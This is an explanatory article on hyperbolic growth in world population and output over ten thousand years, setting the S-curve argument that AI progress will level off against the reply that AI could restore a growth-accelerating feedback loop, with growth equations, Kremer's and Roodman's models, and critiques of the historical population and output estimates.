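# Hyperbolic growth in world history and the claim that AI progress must level off

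## What do the S-curve argument and the hyperbolic-growth reply claim?

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Several researchers think world population and economic output grew this way for thousands of years. Others disagree, and population growth has slowed sharply since the late 1960s. Sceptics of rapid change from artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that AI will level off because technologies follow an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. Some who expect large changes reply that growth in the world as a whole sped up for millennia while one technology after another levelled off.

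The sceptics are responding to a set of views that Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls the "superintelligence perspective". These views hold that AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems within a few years, and that this feedback will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human. They predict that the world will then change very fast, perhaps with faster economic growth than any on record.

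### Output and its growth rate

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. It is the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of national output. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, which covers the years 1 to 2025, also adjusts for differences in living costs between countries. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts GWP at $74 trillion in 2019, twice its level in 2000. Roodman uses 1990 dollars, while Our World in Data uses 2021 dollars. The choice of base year changes the dollar figures but has little effect on growth rates, which is one reason the debate focuses on growth rates.

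The growth rate of a quantity is its change over a year as a share of its size. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1% for the year, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At a constant 3.1%, output would double in about 23 years. An economy that grows at a constant rate adds more output each year, since 3.1% of a larger total is a larger amount. Roodman warns that a quick reader may take "the bigger it gets, the faster it grows" to mean only this. The stronger claim about history is that the growth rate itself rose.

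### Three growth equations

Here y is the quantity (world output, say), t is time in years, and y′ is the speed at which y rises. The growth rate is y′/y.

Exponential growth follows the equation

y′ = sy

In exponential growth, a quantity y grows at a constant rate s, whatever its size. From a starting value y₀ it follows y = y₀e^(st), and every doubling takes the same time, ln 2 divided by s. World output doubled in the 19 years between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of about 3.7% a year.

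Logistic growth, the mathematician's S-curve, follows

y′ = ry(1 − y/K)

On a logistic curve, a quantity y has a growth rate of r(1 − y/K), where K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate without one. The growth rate is 99% of r when y is at 1% of the ceiling, half of r at the midpoint, and a tenth of r at 90% of the ceiling. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University describes the logistic as an exponential with one more term, for an effect such as overcrowding, which starts out very small and comes to dominate. So the early part of the curve reveals very little about the height of the ceiling. A quantity of size 1 grows at 0.99r under a ceiling of 100 and at 0.9999r under a ceiling of 10,000, and no one could tell the two apart from historical data.

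Hyperbolic growth follows

y′ = sy^(1+B), with B greater than zero

Here the growth rate is sy^B, so it rises as a power of the quantity y. The exponent B is the scale effect. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling y doubles the growth rate, and if B is 0.55, doubling y raises it by 46%.

The physicist and cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used this equation for world population in 1960. Roodman (2020) recounts in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that they tied the choice of equation to how people interact. Exponential growth requires no interaction. If two towns each grow by 2% a year, their combined population also grows by 2% a year. As numbers rise, growth slows if people compete for something scarce, but it can speed up if they copy each other's inventions.

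To solve the hyperbolic equation, divide both sides by y^(1+B) and integrate. The result is y^(−B) = sB(T − t), or

y = (sB(T − t))^(−1/B)

The constant T depends on the starting point. If y equals y₀ at time zero, then T equals y₀^(−B)/(sB). As t approaches T, the bracket shrinks to zero and y grows without bound. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and T is the singular date.

When B = 1, y is proportional to 1/(T − t), so it doubles whenever the time left before T halves. When B = 0.5, y is proportional to 1/(T − t)², so it quadruples whenever the time left halves. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits the first curve to world population between the years 1 and 1973 and the second to world output over the same period.

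### How fast the doublings shorten

The solution also gives the doubling times. When the quantity has size y, the time left before T is y^(−B)/(sB). Doubling y multiplies this remaining time by 2^(−B). Each doubling therefore takes the same fraction of the time that remains, which makes it 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. That is half as long for B = 1 and about 68% as long for B = 0.55.

Roodman prefers the second value, B = 0.55, for GWP since 10,000 BCE. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019. With B = 0.55, the next doubling would take 13 years, the one after it 9 and the third 6. Each doubling would take about 0.68 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 13/(1 − 0.68), or about 41 years. Other values of B would give different schedules.

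| Scale effect B | Next doubling after 2019 (years) | Second (years) | Third (years) | All later doublings together (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 19 | 19 | 19 | no finite sum |
| 0.5 | 13.4 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 46 |
| 0.55 | 13.0 | 8.9 | 6.1 | 41 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 19 |

Most of the increase in output on such a curve comes shortly before the singular date. With B = 0.55, output reaches eight times its 2019 level after 28 years. About seven years before the singular date, growth passes 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth in much of the literature on AI and the economy. The tenth doubling, which takes output to about a thousand times its 2019 level, ends less than a year before that date.

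This illustrates the arithmetic and is not a fitted forecast. It uses only one doubling in the historical record and doesn't allow for chance. It has also already diverged from actual growth, since a curve with these numbers has world output growing by more than 5% in 2026, well above the IMF's 3.1%.

### What a singular date means

No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, and Ord doubts that anyone who works with these models believes otherwise. They expect the formula to stop matching reality before the singular date T. They treat that date as physicists often treat infinities in their equations, as a sign of where the model must break down and something it leaves out must take over. That something may well be a ceiling, since a hyperbola, like an exponential, can be the early part of a curve that later flattens. A hyperbola may fit for only a short time and still cover an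 enormous range of sizes, because so much of the growth happens as T approaches.

Exponential growth eventually passes any level, but unlike hyperbolic growth, it does not reach infinity by a finite date. Roodman repeats the economist Robert Solow's quip that saying a quantity will eventually exceed any bound is quite different from saying it "will exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

However, shrinking doubling times don't always mean that growth becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord considers the equation y′ = y log y, in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of size rather than a power of it. Successive doubling times then shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on. y eventually grows faster than any exponential, but it stays finite at every date because the sum of those fractions is infinite. The growth rate can therefore keep rising without growth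 being hyperbolic, and a few noisy data points may not distinguish the two patterns.

### The S-curve argument

The S-curve argument is that growth uses up the inputs that drive it. *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves*, a blog post prompted by charts of AI progress, argues that a feedback loop driving growth goes into reverse once the energy, materials or unexploited efficiencies run out. On this account, long-run growth looks exponential only because new S-curves keep stacking on top of old ones, and eventually there will be no new ones. The post gives no date for this, and it grants that all growth so far looks like a flat line compared with what is physically possible.

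The claim that AI will level off soon requires an estimate of when. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* explicitly predicts that limits will set in at about the time AI reaches the human level of knowledge, give or take a factor of ten. Others try to infer the date from data or from the methods of AI development. According to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*, the 2026 report of AI100, Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, says that scaling (building larger models with more data and computing power) is hitting limits.

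Ge, Bastani and Bastani's *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to locate the S-curve's bend from data. The research group METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR had found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models from the same data and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, which had already passed when they wrote. Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language models and one for "reasoning", the newer practice of training models to work through a problem in steps. Its midpoints fall in November 2024 and June 2026. In this model, a new technology can drive growth just as an old one flattens, and the product keeps rising steeply until the last technology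 passes its midpoint. Progress then plateaus unless another breakthrough arrives.

Ge and colleagues offer this as a rival hypothesis, not a rigorous forecast, and they accept that continued exponential growth is plausible. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) lists their fit first among forecasts that put the bend too early ("sigmoid" means an S-curve).

The S-curve argument is, in short, that technologies saturate and AI is a technology, so AI's effects will level off soon. The full argument needs four premises. After each premise, the title of the section with the relevant evidence is in italics.

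1. Every technology grows along an S-curve and levels off at a ceiling. (*Can each technology level off while the whole keeps accelerating?*)
2. AI is a technology in the sense that matters here, so its capabilities will level off. (*How could AI restart the acceleration?*)
3. The ceiling is near enough for the levelling to come soon. (*Can each technology level off while the whole keeps accelerating?*)
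4. When AI's capabilities level off, its effects on the world economy level off with them. (*How could AI restart the acceleration?* and *What could hold growth down even with very capable AI?*)

People who use the argument in conversation tend to state the first two and leave the others unspoken.

### The hyperbolic-growth reply

The reply allows for ceilings on single technologies, but it concerns how total population or output changed while those technologies levelled off. Roodman gives most of its elements. A larger economy has more capacity to innovate, and ideas spread without getting used up, so growth leads to more growth. In the last century or so, people in most of the world began to have fewer children as they grew richer, which weakened one part of this feedback loop. Roodman considers AI the most plausible way for the long-run pattern to resume, if it does.

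As a chain of premises, the reply looks like this:

1. World population and output grew at rising rates for thousands of years. (*What do the records of population and output show over ten thousand years?*, *What does the record predict once chance is built into the model?* and *Is it one accelerating curve or a few separate jumps?*)
2. Throughout that time, single technologies kept levelling off. (*Can each technology level off while the whole keeps accelerating?*)
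3. A feedback loop drove the acceleration: more people found more ideas, ideas raised output, and output supported more people. (*Why would growth speed up as the world gets bigger?*)
4. The demographic transition, the shift to low death rates and then low birth rates, cut the loop, because extra output no longer led to extra people. (*Why did the acceleration stop in the twentieth century?*)
5. AI may restore the loop, if output can pay for more AI systems and those systems can do the inventive work that once required more people. (*How could AI restart the acceleration?*, *What could hold growth down even with very capable AI?* and *What would show that growth is accelerating again, and what do the figures show?*)

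The first two premises of this argument are enough to support the modest conclusion that the levelling off of single technologies is not, by itself, a reason to expect the whole economy to level off. The bolder conclusion that world growth may accelerate again because of AI needs all five premises, and would fail if, for instance, the historical acceleration had some cause that AI cannot reproduce.

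## What do the records of population and output show over ten thousand years?

World population grew from perhaps 4 million people in 10,000 BCE to more than 7 billion in 2015, while its annual growth rate rose from a few thousandths of a percent to well over 1%. But modern censuses began only in the late eighteenth century and became widespread in the nineteenth, so the long record behind the hyperbolic-growth reply consists mostly of estimates.

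### How the population series came about

Genes and archaeological remains could, in principle, show how many people once lived. The ages of mutations in today's gene pool hint at past expansions and declines, and larger populations leave more bones, tools and pots. Newberry (2023) surveys the main datasets in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* and concludes that neither method can yet give reliable world totals. The remaining option is what Newberry calls "educated guess-work", which at its best means adding up regional estimates and adjusting them in light of history.

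Many of the population guesses in use go back to an article and a book. In *Scientific American* in 1960, the ecologist Edward Deevey estimated Stone Age populations by multiplying an area by a density. For 300,000 BCE, Roodman reports, Deevey assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre across 85 million square kilometres, giving about 1 million people. The book is the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Richard Jones and Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases. Its world totals from 200 BCE on are sums of regional estimates based mainly on historical sources, such as Roman and Chinese censuses. Its earlier totals are based on archaeology and anthropology.

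The economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combined these figures into one series to test whether population grows faster when it is larger. The series uses Deevey's figures before 10,000 BCE, the atlas from then until 1900, and mostly United Nations figures from 1920. Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) and De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), among other papers, reused it.

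The main alternative is HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, which gives climate researchers maps of past population and land use. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) describes version 3.2, which covers 10,000 BCE to 2015.

The table below uses Kremer's population figures up to 1950 and HYDE's for 2015. The world total has since passed 8 billion. Each growth rate is the constant annual rate that would produce the change in population from one date to the next.

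| Interval | Population at start (millions) | Population at end (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 | 5 | 0.0045% | 15,500 |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 | 50 | 0.058% | 1,200 |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 | 170 | 0.12% | 570 |
| 1–1000 CE | 170 | 265 | 0.044% | 1,560 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 425 | 0.095% | 730 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 | 720 | 0.21% | 330 |
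| 1750–1950 | 720 | 2,516 | 0.63% | 110 |
| 1950–2015 | 2,516 | 7,257 | 1.6% | 43 |

The growth rate rises in every row except the first millennium CE, when it was about a third of what it had been in the previous thousand years. Kremer's series has no growth between 200 and 400. A larger population should grow faster on a hyperbolic curve, so a slowdown this long needs some other explanation, such as disease or the collapse of empires.

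Other estimates suggest a more severe slowdown. In a U.S. Census Bureau comparison, the demographer Jean-Noël Biraben's series puts world population at 255 million in 1 CE and 254 million in 1000, while the United Nations' 1999 figures are 300 million and 310 million.

Growth was also interrupted for shorter periods, which the table's long intervals hide. Population fell from 360 million in 1200 to 350 million in 1400, after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. It was flat between 1600 and 1650, when the Thirty Years' War devastated Central Europe and the Ming dynasty fell in China. The table's last row averages over a rise and a fall in the growth rate, which peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s.

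### Where the output figures come from

Gross world product is population multiplied by output per person, or income per person. Nobody has measured income per person for the distant past. The standard figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who first estimated world income from 1820 onwards and later added earlier dates, including the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Even between 1500 and 1820, much of the growth was an assumption. According to De Long, Maddison assumed that income per person stayed constant in Asia and Africa, grew by 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and by 0.2% a year in Western Europe.

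De Long went back a million years by inferring income from population growth. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, the two rose together, and each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long read this as a Malthusian relationship, in which people have more surviving children when they produce more than they need for subsistence. Applied to Kremer's population figures, it gives an income of about $340 when population hardly grows, and about $117 more when it grows by 0.1% a year. (All these figures are in 1990 dollars.)

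De Long's preferred series also allows for new kinds of goods. He estimated that about three-quarters of world spending went on things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied growth in income since then by an extra factor of four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. Income per person rises about 34-fold between 1800 and 2000 with the adjustment and about eightfold without it.

Roodman rejects both steps. The link between income and population growth comes from a period when the world was leaving the Malthusian regime, so it may not hold for earlier millennia. Any adjustment for new and better goods after 1800 should also extend to earlier centuries, because the quality and variety of goods improved between 800 and 1800 too. Roodman instead sets income at $400 for 10,000 BCE and earlier, a figure Maddison used for subsistence, and uses Maddison's estimates from 1 CE. To fill the gaps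 before 1500, Roodman assumes that income rose whenever population did, with the logarithms of the two in proportion.

| Year | Income per person, Roodman | Income per person, De Long | World output, Roodman (billions) | World output, De Long (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | $400 | $344 | $1.6 | $1.4 |
| 1 CE | $467 | $404 | $78 | $69 |
| 1000 | $453 | $494 | $120 | $131 |
| 1500 | $625 | $512 | $274 | $218 |
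| 1820 (Roodman), 1800 (De Long) | $712 | $722 | $741 | $650 |
| 1950 | $2,104 | $2,138 | $5,318 | $5,379 |

The De Long columns leave out the adjustment for new goods. The two methods give different answers about whether people got richer or poorer in the first millennium CE. Roodman counts this against De Long, whose method failed to predict the fall in income that Maddison later estimated. But Roodman's interpolation has a similar weakness. It makes world income fall between 1300 and 1400 because population fell, although historians think the Black Death left surviving Europeans better off.

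The totals in the two series are nevertheless close, because both mostly reflect population. In Roodman's figures, population grew about 260-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1820, while income per person grew 1.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, population accounts for about 90% of the rise in output. So before about 1800, a curve's fit to output adds little evidence beyond its fit to population. De Long's output series is even less independent of population, because faster population growth raises both the number of people and the estimated income per person. Income adds much evidence of its own only from the nineteenth century. Between 1820 and 1950 it tripled, while population grew 2.4-fold.

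### Copied and invented figures

De Long says the population estimates are nearly all close together, but that this doesn't mean they are correct, "just that they are the same". They are similar largely because authors copied and adjusted each other's work. McEvedy and Jones relied on estimates from decades earlier, Maddison used their atlas extensively for the years before 1500, and HYDE draws on both. Newberry concludes that few, if any, of the datasets are independent. Newberry also notes that McEvedy and Jones based their estimates before 10,000 BCE partly on the density of modern gorilla populations.

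In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021; published in the *Journal of Economic History* in 2023), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane gives the most detailed account of how weak the atlas is. McEvedy and Jones were open about this themselves, writing that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often". For Burma they cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet their figures start in 400 BCE.

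Guinnane finds that many of the atlas's numbers seem to come from a round growth rate its two authors picked in advance. In the atlas, population exactly doubles between the years 1 and 1000 in 35% of the countries listed. They also reused one country's population history for another. Afghanistan has half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800.

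They chose a low world total for the year 1 because it fitted better on the "exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth", so that total can't be used as evidence for the curve.

Kremer had considered this kind of problem and argued that it should not create a false acceleration. If an estimate is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so random errors make small populations appear to grow quickly, which is the opposite of the hyperbolic pattern. Filling gaps with an exponential curve also builds in a constant growth rate, not a rising one. This defence is reasonable for the record as a whole but weaker for the first millennium CE. Too low a total for the year 1 makes growth over the next thousand years look faster, which hides part of a stall that counts against any smoothly accelerating curve.

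Guinnane mainly criticizes economists who use the atlas for individual countries. World totals are somewhat more reliable, since an overestimate for one country can offset an underestimate for another. But the errors don't cancel when the figures for many countries rest on the same guess, or when the population of a whole continent is uncertain. Later work has narrowed the estimates of the population of North America north of Mexico City before European contact, but only to between 1.2 million and 6.1 million.

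Historians can produce better figures where records survive. For England and Wales, Wrigley and Schofield started from the 1841 census and worked back to 1541 using estimates of births, deaths and migration. They found that population shrank by 0.07% a year between 1650 and 1700, whereas the atlas shows growth of 0.26% a year. If the atlas can get the direction wrong for seventeenth-century England, its growth rates for most of the ancient world deserve very little trust.

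### HYDE's error ranges

Klein Goldewijk and colleagues, who developed HYDE, give their estimates a margin of error of close to 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for 1 CE, 25% for 1700 and 5% for 1900. They based these margins partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on their own judgement.

| Year | Kremer (millions) | HYDE (millions) | HYDE's range (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 4.4 | under 0.01 to 8.9 |
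| 5000 BCE | 5 | 19 | 2 to 36 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 232 | 58 to 406 |
| 1000 | 265 | 323 | 176 to 568 |
| 1700 | 610 | 592 | 444 to 740 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 1,643 | 1,561 to 1,725 |

Kremer's series and HYDE differ most in their population estimates for 5000 BCE, which greatly affects how much early growth appears to have sped up. Population grew about 16 times faster in the five thousand years after that date than in the five thousand years before it in Kremer's series, but only 1.7 times faster in HYDE.

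Experts disagree about which dataset to use. Newberry considers HYDE slightly preferable to the atlas, mainly because its recent figures are better. Roodman avoids HYDE's population figures because many of them are interpolations, and fitting a model to interpolated points treats them as new information. A newer version, HYDE 3.3, extends to 2023, but it hasn't resolved the disagreement. pastclim's *HYDE_3.3_baseline*, a manual page for software that distributes the data, directs users to the 2017 paper because version 3.3 has no publication of its own.

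### What errors of this size leave standing

Even at the extremes of HYDE's ranges, population growth sped up after 1700. If only 10,000 people were alive in 10,000 BCE and 406 million in 1 CE, growth would have averaged about 0.11% a year between those dates. The fastest average growth the ranges allow between 1 CE and 1700 is 0.15% a year, while the slowest they allow between 1700 and 1900 is 0.37%. Since 1950, growth has averaged 1.6% a year, more than ten times the average between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE.

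That conclusion is hard to overturn even if HYDE's ranges are too narrow, because the periods are so long. A twofold error in an estimate changes the average growth rate over 10,000 years by only 0.007 percentage points.

Some independent evidence also points to an earlier acceleration. Newberry cites a 2011 genetic study by Gignoux, Henn and Mountain, which found that populations grew five times as fast with the invention of agriculture as in earlier hunter-gatherer expansions.

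The shape of the curve between about 5000 BCE and 1500 CE is much less certain. HYDE's population ranges allow average growth of 0.01% to 0.11% a year between 5000 BCE and 1 CE. For the first millennium CE, they allow anything from a decline of 0.08% a year to growth of 0.23%. The growth rate may have risen steadily through these periods, or it may have jumped with farming and then stayed about the same for thousands of years. We can't tell which from the output figures, because they contain the errors in the population figures and add guesses about income.

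These errors are tiny in percentage points, but the hyperbolic model depends on proportions. It predicts how many times faster a world of 50 million people should grow than a world of 5 million, and the growth rates in this part of the record could be several times too high or too low. Roodman's main estimate changes little when all the early figures move up or down together by HYDE's margins (*What does the record predict once chance is built into the model?*). Errors that bend the curve in the middle are more serious, and are part of the researcher Ben Garfinkel's case against the hyperbolic reading (*Is it one accelerating curve or a few separate jumps?*).

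## Why would growth speed up as the world gets bigger?

The best-known explanation is a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output supports a larger population. In Kremer's model of this loop, the percentage growth rate of the population is proportional to its size, so the scale effect B is 1.

### The two halves of the loop

The link from output to population comes from Thomas Malthus. In a Malthusian economy, better farming makes people richer for a while, so more of their children survive. The land then gets more crowded, and income falls back to where it started. In the long run, technology determines population size but has little effect on living standards.

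In 1960 the economist Simon Kuznets argued that a larger population advances technology faster because it contains more geniuses, and everyone can benefit from what they discover. In 1965 Ester Boserup proposed instead that need drives invention, because a population that outgrows its food supply has to adopt new methods. Kremer prefers Kuznets's version. If need drove invention, people should have put less effort into it as they grew richer, yet income and the pace of technological change rose together over most of history.

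Ronald Lee combined the two halves in a 1988 model with fixed natural resources, in which population and technology affect each other's growth. As Roodman explains, growth rates in Lee's equations depend on the logarithms of population and technology. Growth can therefore keep speeding up without reaching infinity at a finite date, as in Ord's example y′ = y log y. Kremer's version replaces the logarithms with powers, which makes growth reach infinity at a finite date.

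The loop works only if ideas are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A plough is rival because two farmers can't use it in different fields at the same time, but any number of farmers can use the same plough design. Suppose one person in a million comes up with a useful invention each year. A world of 10 million people gets 10 inventions a year and a world of 100 million gets 100, and everyone in the larger world can use all 100. If inventions were rival, the larger world would have to divide its 100 among ten times as many people, so each person would be no better equipped than in the smaller world.

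Because ideas spread, what matters for growth is the total population of all the places in contact with each other. The model therefore doesn't predict that large countries will grow faster than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was much richer. Belgium invented little of the technology it uses, but it has the skills and institutions to use what others invented.

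### Kremer's model

Let p be the number of people and A the level of technology. People produce output Y on a fixed amount of land:

Y = A p^a, with a between 0 and 1

The exponent a is below 1 because each extra worker has less land to work with. If a is 0.6, doubling the population raises output by only 52%, and output per person falls by 24%.

Income per person is Y/p, or A p^(a−1). Kremer assumes that population rises or falls immediately until income is at subsistence. Holding income constant and solving for p gives

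p proportional to A^(1/(1−a))

For a = 0.6 the exponent is 2.5, so a doubling of technology supports 5.7 times as many people at the same income. It also means that population grows 2.5 times as fast as technology, or in general

p′/p = (1/(1−a)) × A′/A

The remaining step is the growth of technology. Kremer assumes that each person finds ideas at a fixed rate g, however many other people there are, and that each idea raises output by a fixed percentage. Then

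A′/A = gp

and substituting this into the previous equation gives

p′/p = (g/(1−a)) × p

The growth rate of population is proportional to population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* explains that ten times as many people means ten times as many potential inventors, so technology improves ten times as fast. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population would grow exponentially.

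### What if ideas get harder to find?

The equation A′/A = gp implies that the thousandth invention is as easy to make as the first. It also implies that twice as many people make exactly twice as many discoveries. A more general equation relaxes both assumptions:

A′/A = g p^m A^(−b)

The exponent m is below 1 if people duplicate each other's work. The economist Charles Jones uses 0.75. It is above 1 if people invent more when there are more others to learn from. Kuznets believed they do, because so much innovation happens in cities. The exponent b measures diminishing returns to research. If b is positive, each further 1% gain in technology takes more effort than the last.

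In the Malthusian regime, A is proportional to p^(1−a), so A^(−b) is proportional to p^(−b(1−a)). The growth rate of population is then proportional to p^B, where

B = m − b(1−a)

Growth is hyperbolic if B is positive, which requires b to be less than m/(1−a). For m = 1 and a = 0.6, b must be less than 2.5.

| m | b | B, if a = 0.6 | Change in the growth rate when population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
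| 1 | 0 | 1 | +100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +74% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.55 | +46% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 3.1 | −0.24 | −15% |

The third row matches Roodman's preferred B of 0.55 for world output, but many other pairs of m and b would too.

Jones derives an equivalent condition and explains it in terms of whether technical progress outpaces crowding on fixed land. Non-rival ideas alone don't guarantee that it does. If b is above the limit, technology and population still grow forever in Jones's model, but population growth doesn't accelerate and income per person never takes off.

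The table's last row uses an estimate for the modern United States from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). They measured research productivity, defined as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. They measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. To count researchers, they divided US spending on research and other intellectual products by the pay of highly educated workers. This effective number of researchers had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity had slowed somewhat, so research productivity had fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years.

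They estimated b by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls, about 5% a year, by the rate at which technology improves, about 1.5% a year. That puts b above 3. Their working paper gives 3.4 for the whole economy, and Roodman cites 3.1 from the version published in 2020.

Research productivity can fall a lot while b stays small, if the technology improves quickly. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but chips also improved by about 35% a year, so Bloom and colleagues estimate a b of only 0.2. For corn and soybeans, where yields rose much more slowly, their estimates range from 3.8 to 7.2.

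Some people doubt that the cause is ideas getting harder to find. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that burns more fuel without accelerating as it should. Diminishing returns could explain this, but so could a fault in the car. Bloom and colleagues themselves mention that established firms may be spending more on research that only defends their market position. If so, the figure of 3.1 overstates how hard new ideas are to find.

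In this model, ideas get harder to find whenever b is above zero, but growth still accelerates as long as b stays below the limit. So "ideas are getting harder to find", which people often cite as a reason to expect growth to slow, does not by itself imply a slowdown. An estimate of 3.1 for b is above the limit of 2.5, though not far above, and the limit depends on land's share of production. A share of one-third, which Kremer considers generous, would raise the limit to 3 and make B about −0.03, which means almost exactly exponential growth.

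A negative B also can't describe most of history, because population growth did speed up. Kremer combined the long record with modern growth of about 2% a year in technology and 1% in population, and inferred much weaker diminishing returns, with b = 0.6 and m = 1.2. The estimates differ mainly because Kremer's calculation uses the growth of the whole population, while Bloom and colleagues use the number of researchers, which grew by 4.3% a year. For the same technological progress, this faster growth in effort makes technology look much harder to improve.

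### Roodman's reply

Roodman accepts that returns to research have been falling, but argues that returns to all inputs together can still increase. In Roodman's model, a share of output goes back into machines, people, skills and technology, which in turn produce more output. Only natural resources are fixed. In the main example, doubling machines, people and skills raises output by 87%, and doubling technology as well multiplies output by 3.7 in total. This more-than-proportional gain can outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

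Constant output is unstable in this example for any b below 10. Roodman recalculated Bloom and colleagues' figure to fit the model, measuring research by its cost in goods instead of researchers' time, and got 4.0.

But instability doesn't guarantee a take-off. Roodman ran the model twice from ancient times with almost identical starting levels of technology, machines and skills, 0.03117 in one run and 0.03107 in the other. In the first run, the economy barely changed for a very long time, then grew explosively around 1800. In the second, things wore out faster than people replaced them, and the economy shrank.

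The limit is so much higher than 2.5 mostly because production depends less on fixed resources. With a = 0.6, Kremer's simple model gives fixed land a weight of 0.4, while Roodman's example gives natural resources a weight of only 0.1. Kremer also considers a version with capital and a land share of 0.1. In that version B is m − 0.1b, so even b = 3.1 gives B = 0.69.

I find the reply convincing as a point about logic: falling research productivity doesn't by itself rule out accelerating growth.

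But this holds only while extra output keeps producing more of every important input, including people. In the twentieth century, people stopped having more children as they grew richer (*Why did the acceleration stop in the twentieth century?*).

### Does population grow faster when it is larger?

Kremer first tested the model by comparing the world's population at 37 dates, from a million years ago to 1980, with its growth rate over the period after each date. For each extra billion people, annual growth was about 0.5 percentage points higher. The fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as it should if the growth rate is proportional to population.

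That line assumes B = 1. When Kremer estimated the exponent from the data, he got 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08. Leaving out the last two periods, when the fall in fertility may already have affected growth, raised the estimate to 1.22. Both estimates give more weight to longer periods, in which chance events have more time to average out. Without the weights, the estimates were 0.91 and 1.43. Kremer advises treating them all with caution, but they are all far from zero, the value exponential growth would require.

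Roodman objects that the standard errors in Kremer's regression may be too small. In the model, a plague or a good century changes the size of the population, which changes all later growth, but the regression treats each period's chance events as a separate error added at the end. Roodman's own method, which builds chance into the growth process, gives the lower B of 0.55 for output (*What does the record predict once chance is built into the model?*).

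Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that people caused the acceleration. Kremer points out that the same curve could arise if technology sped up its own improvement, with no contribution from population. With a = 2/3, this would need m = 0 and b = −3. But technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War. With those values, it should then have improved eight times as fast, and nothing like that happened.

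Causes that worked alongside population are harder to rule out. In Jones's simulation, people produce 110,000 times as many new ideas a year in the twentieth century as in 25,000 BCE. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108 and the help of earlier discoveries for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from better property rights, which let inventors keep more of what their work is worth. Jones added changes in property rights to make the simulation match the population record, so the 245 may include other causes the model leaves out. Still, the simulation suggests that a larger population is only part of the explanation.

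People may also have become more inventive as they evolved. Kremer's series starts with *Homo erectus*, whose brain was about two-thirds the size of ours, but his model treats them as just as inventive as we are. *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (Collins, 2013) describes a version of the model in which inventiveness evolves, and does so faster in larger populations because they have more mutations. If a disaster shrinks the population in this version, it keeps its inventiveness and recovers faster than in Kremer's model, where it goes back to growing as slowly as when it was last that size.

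### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer's second test compares regions that lost contact with each other. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between them. If the regions began with similar technology and similar population densities, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster.

By 1500, the five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. The people of mainland Australia were hunter-gatherers. Kremer reports that the Tasmanians lacked even mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off.

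| Region | Land area (thousand km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83,980 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38,430 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7,690 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
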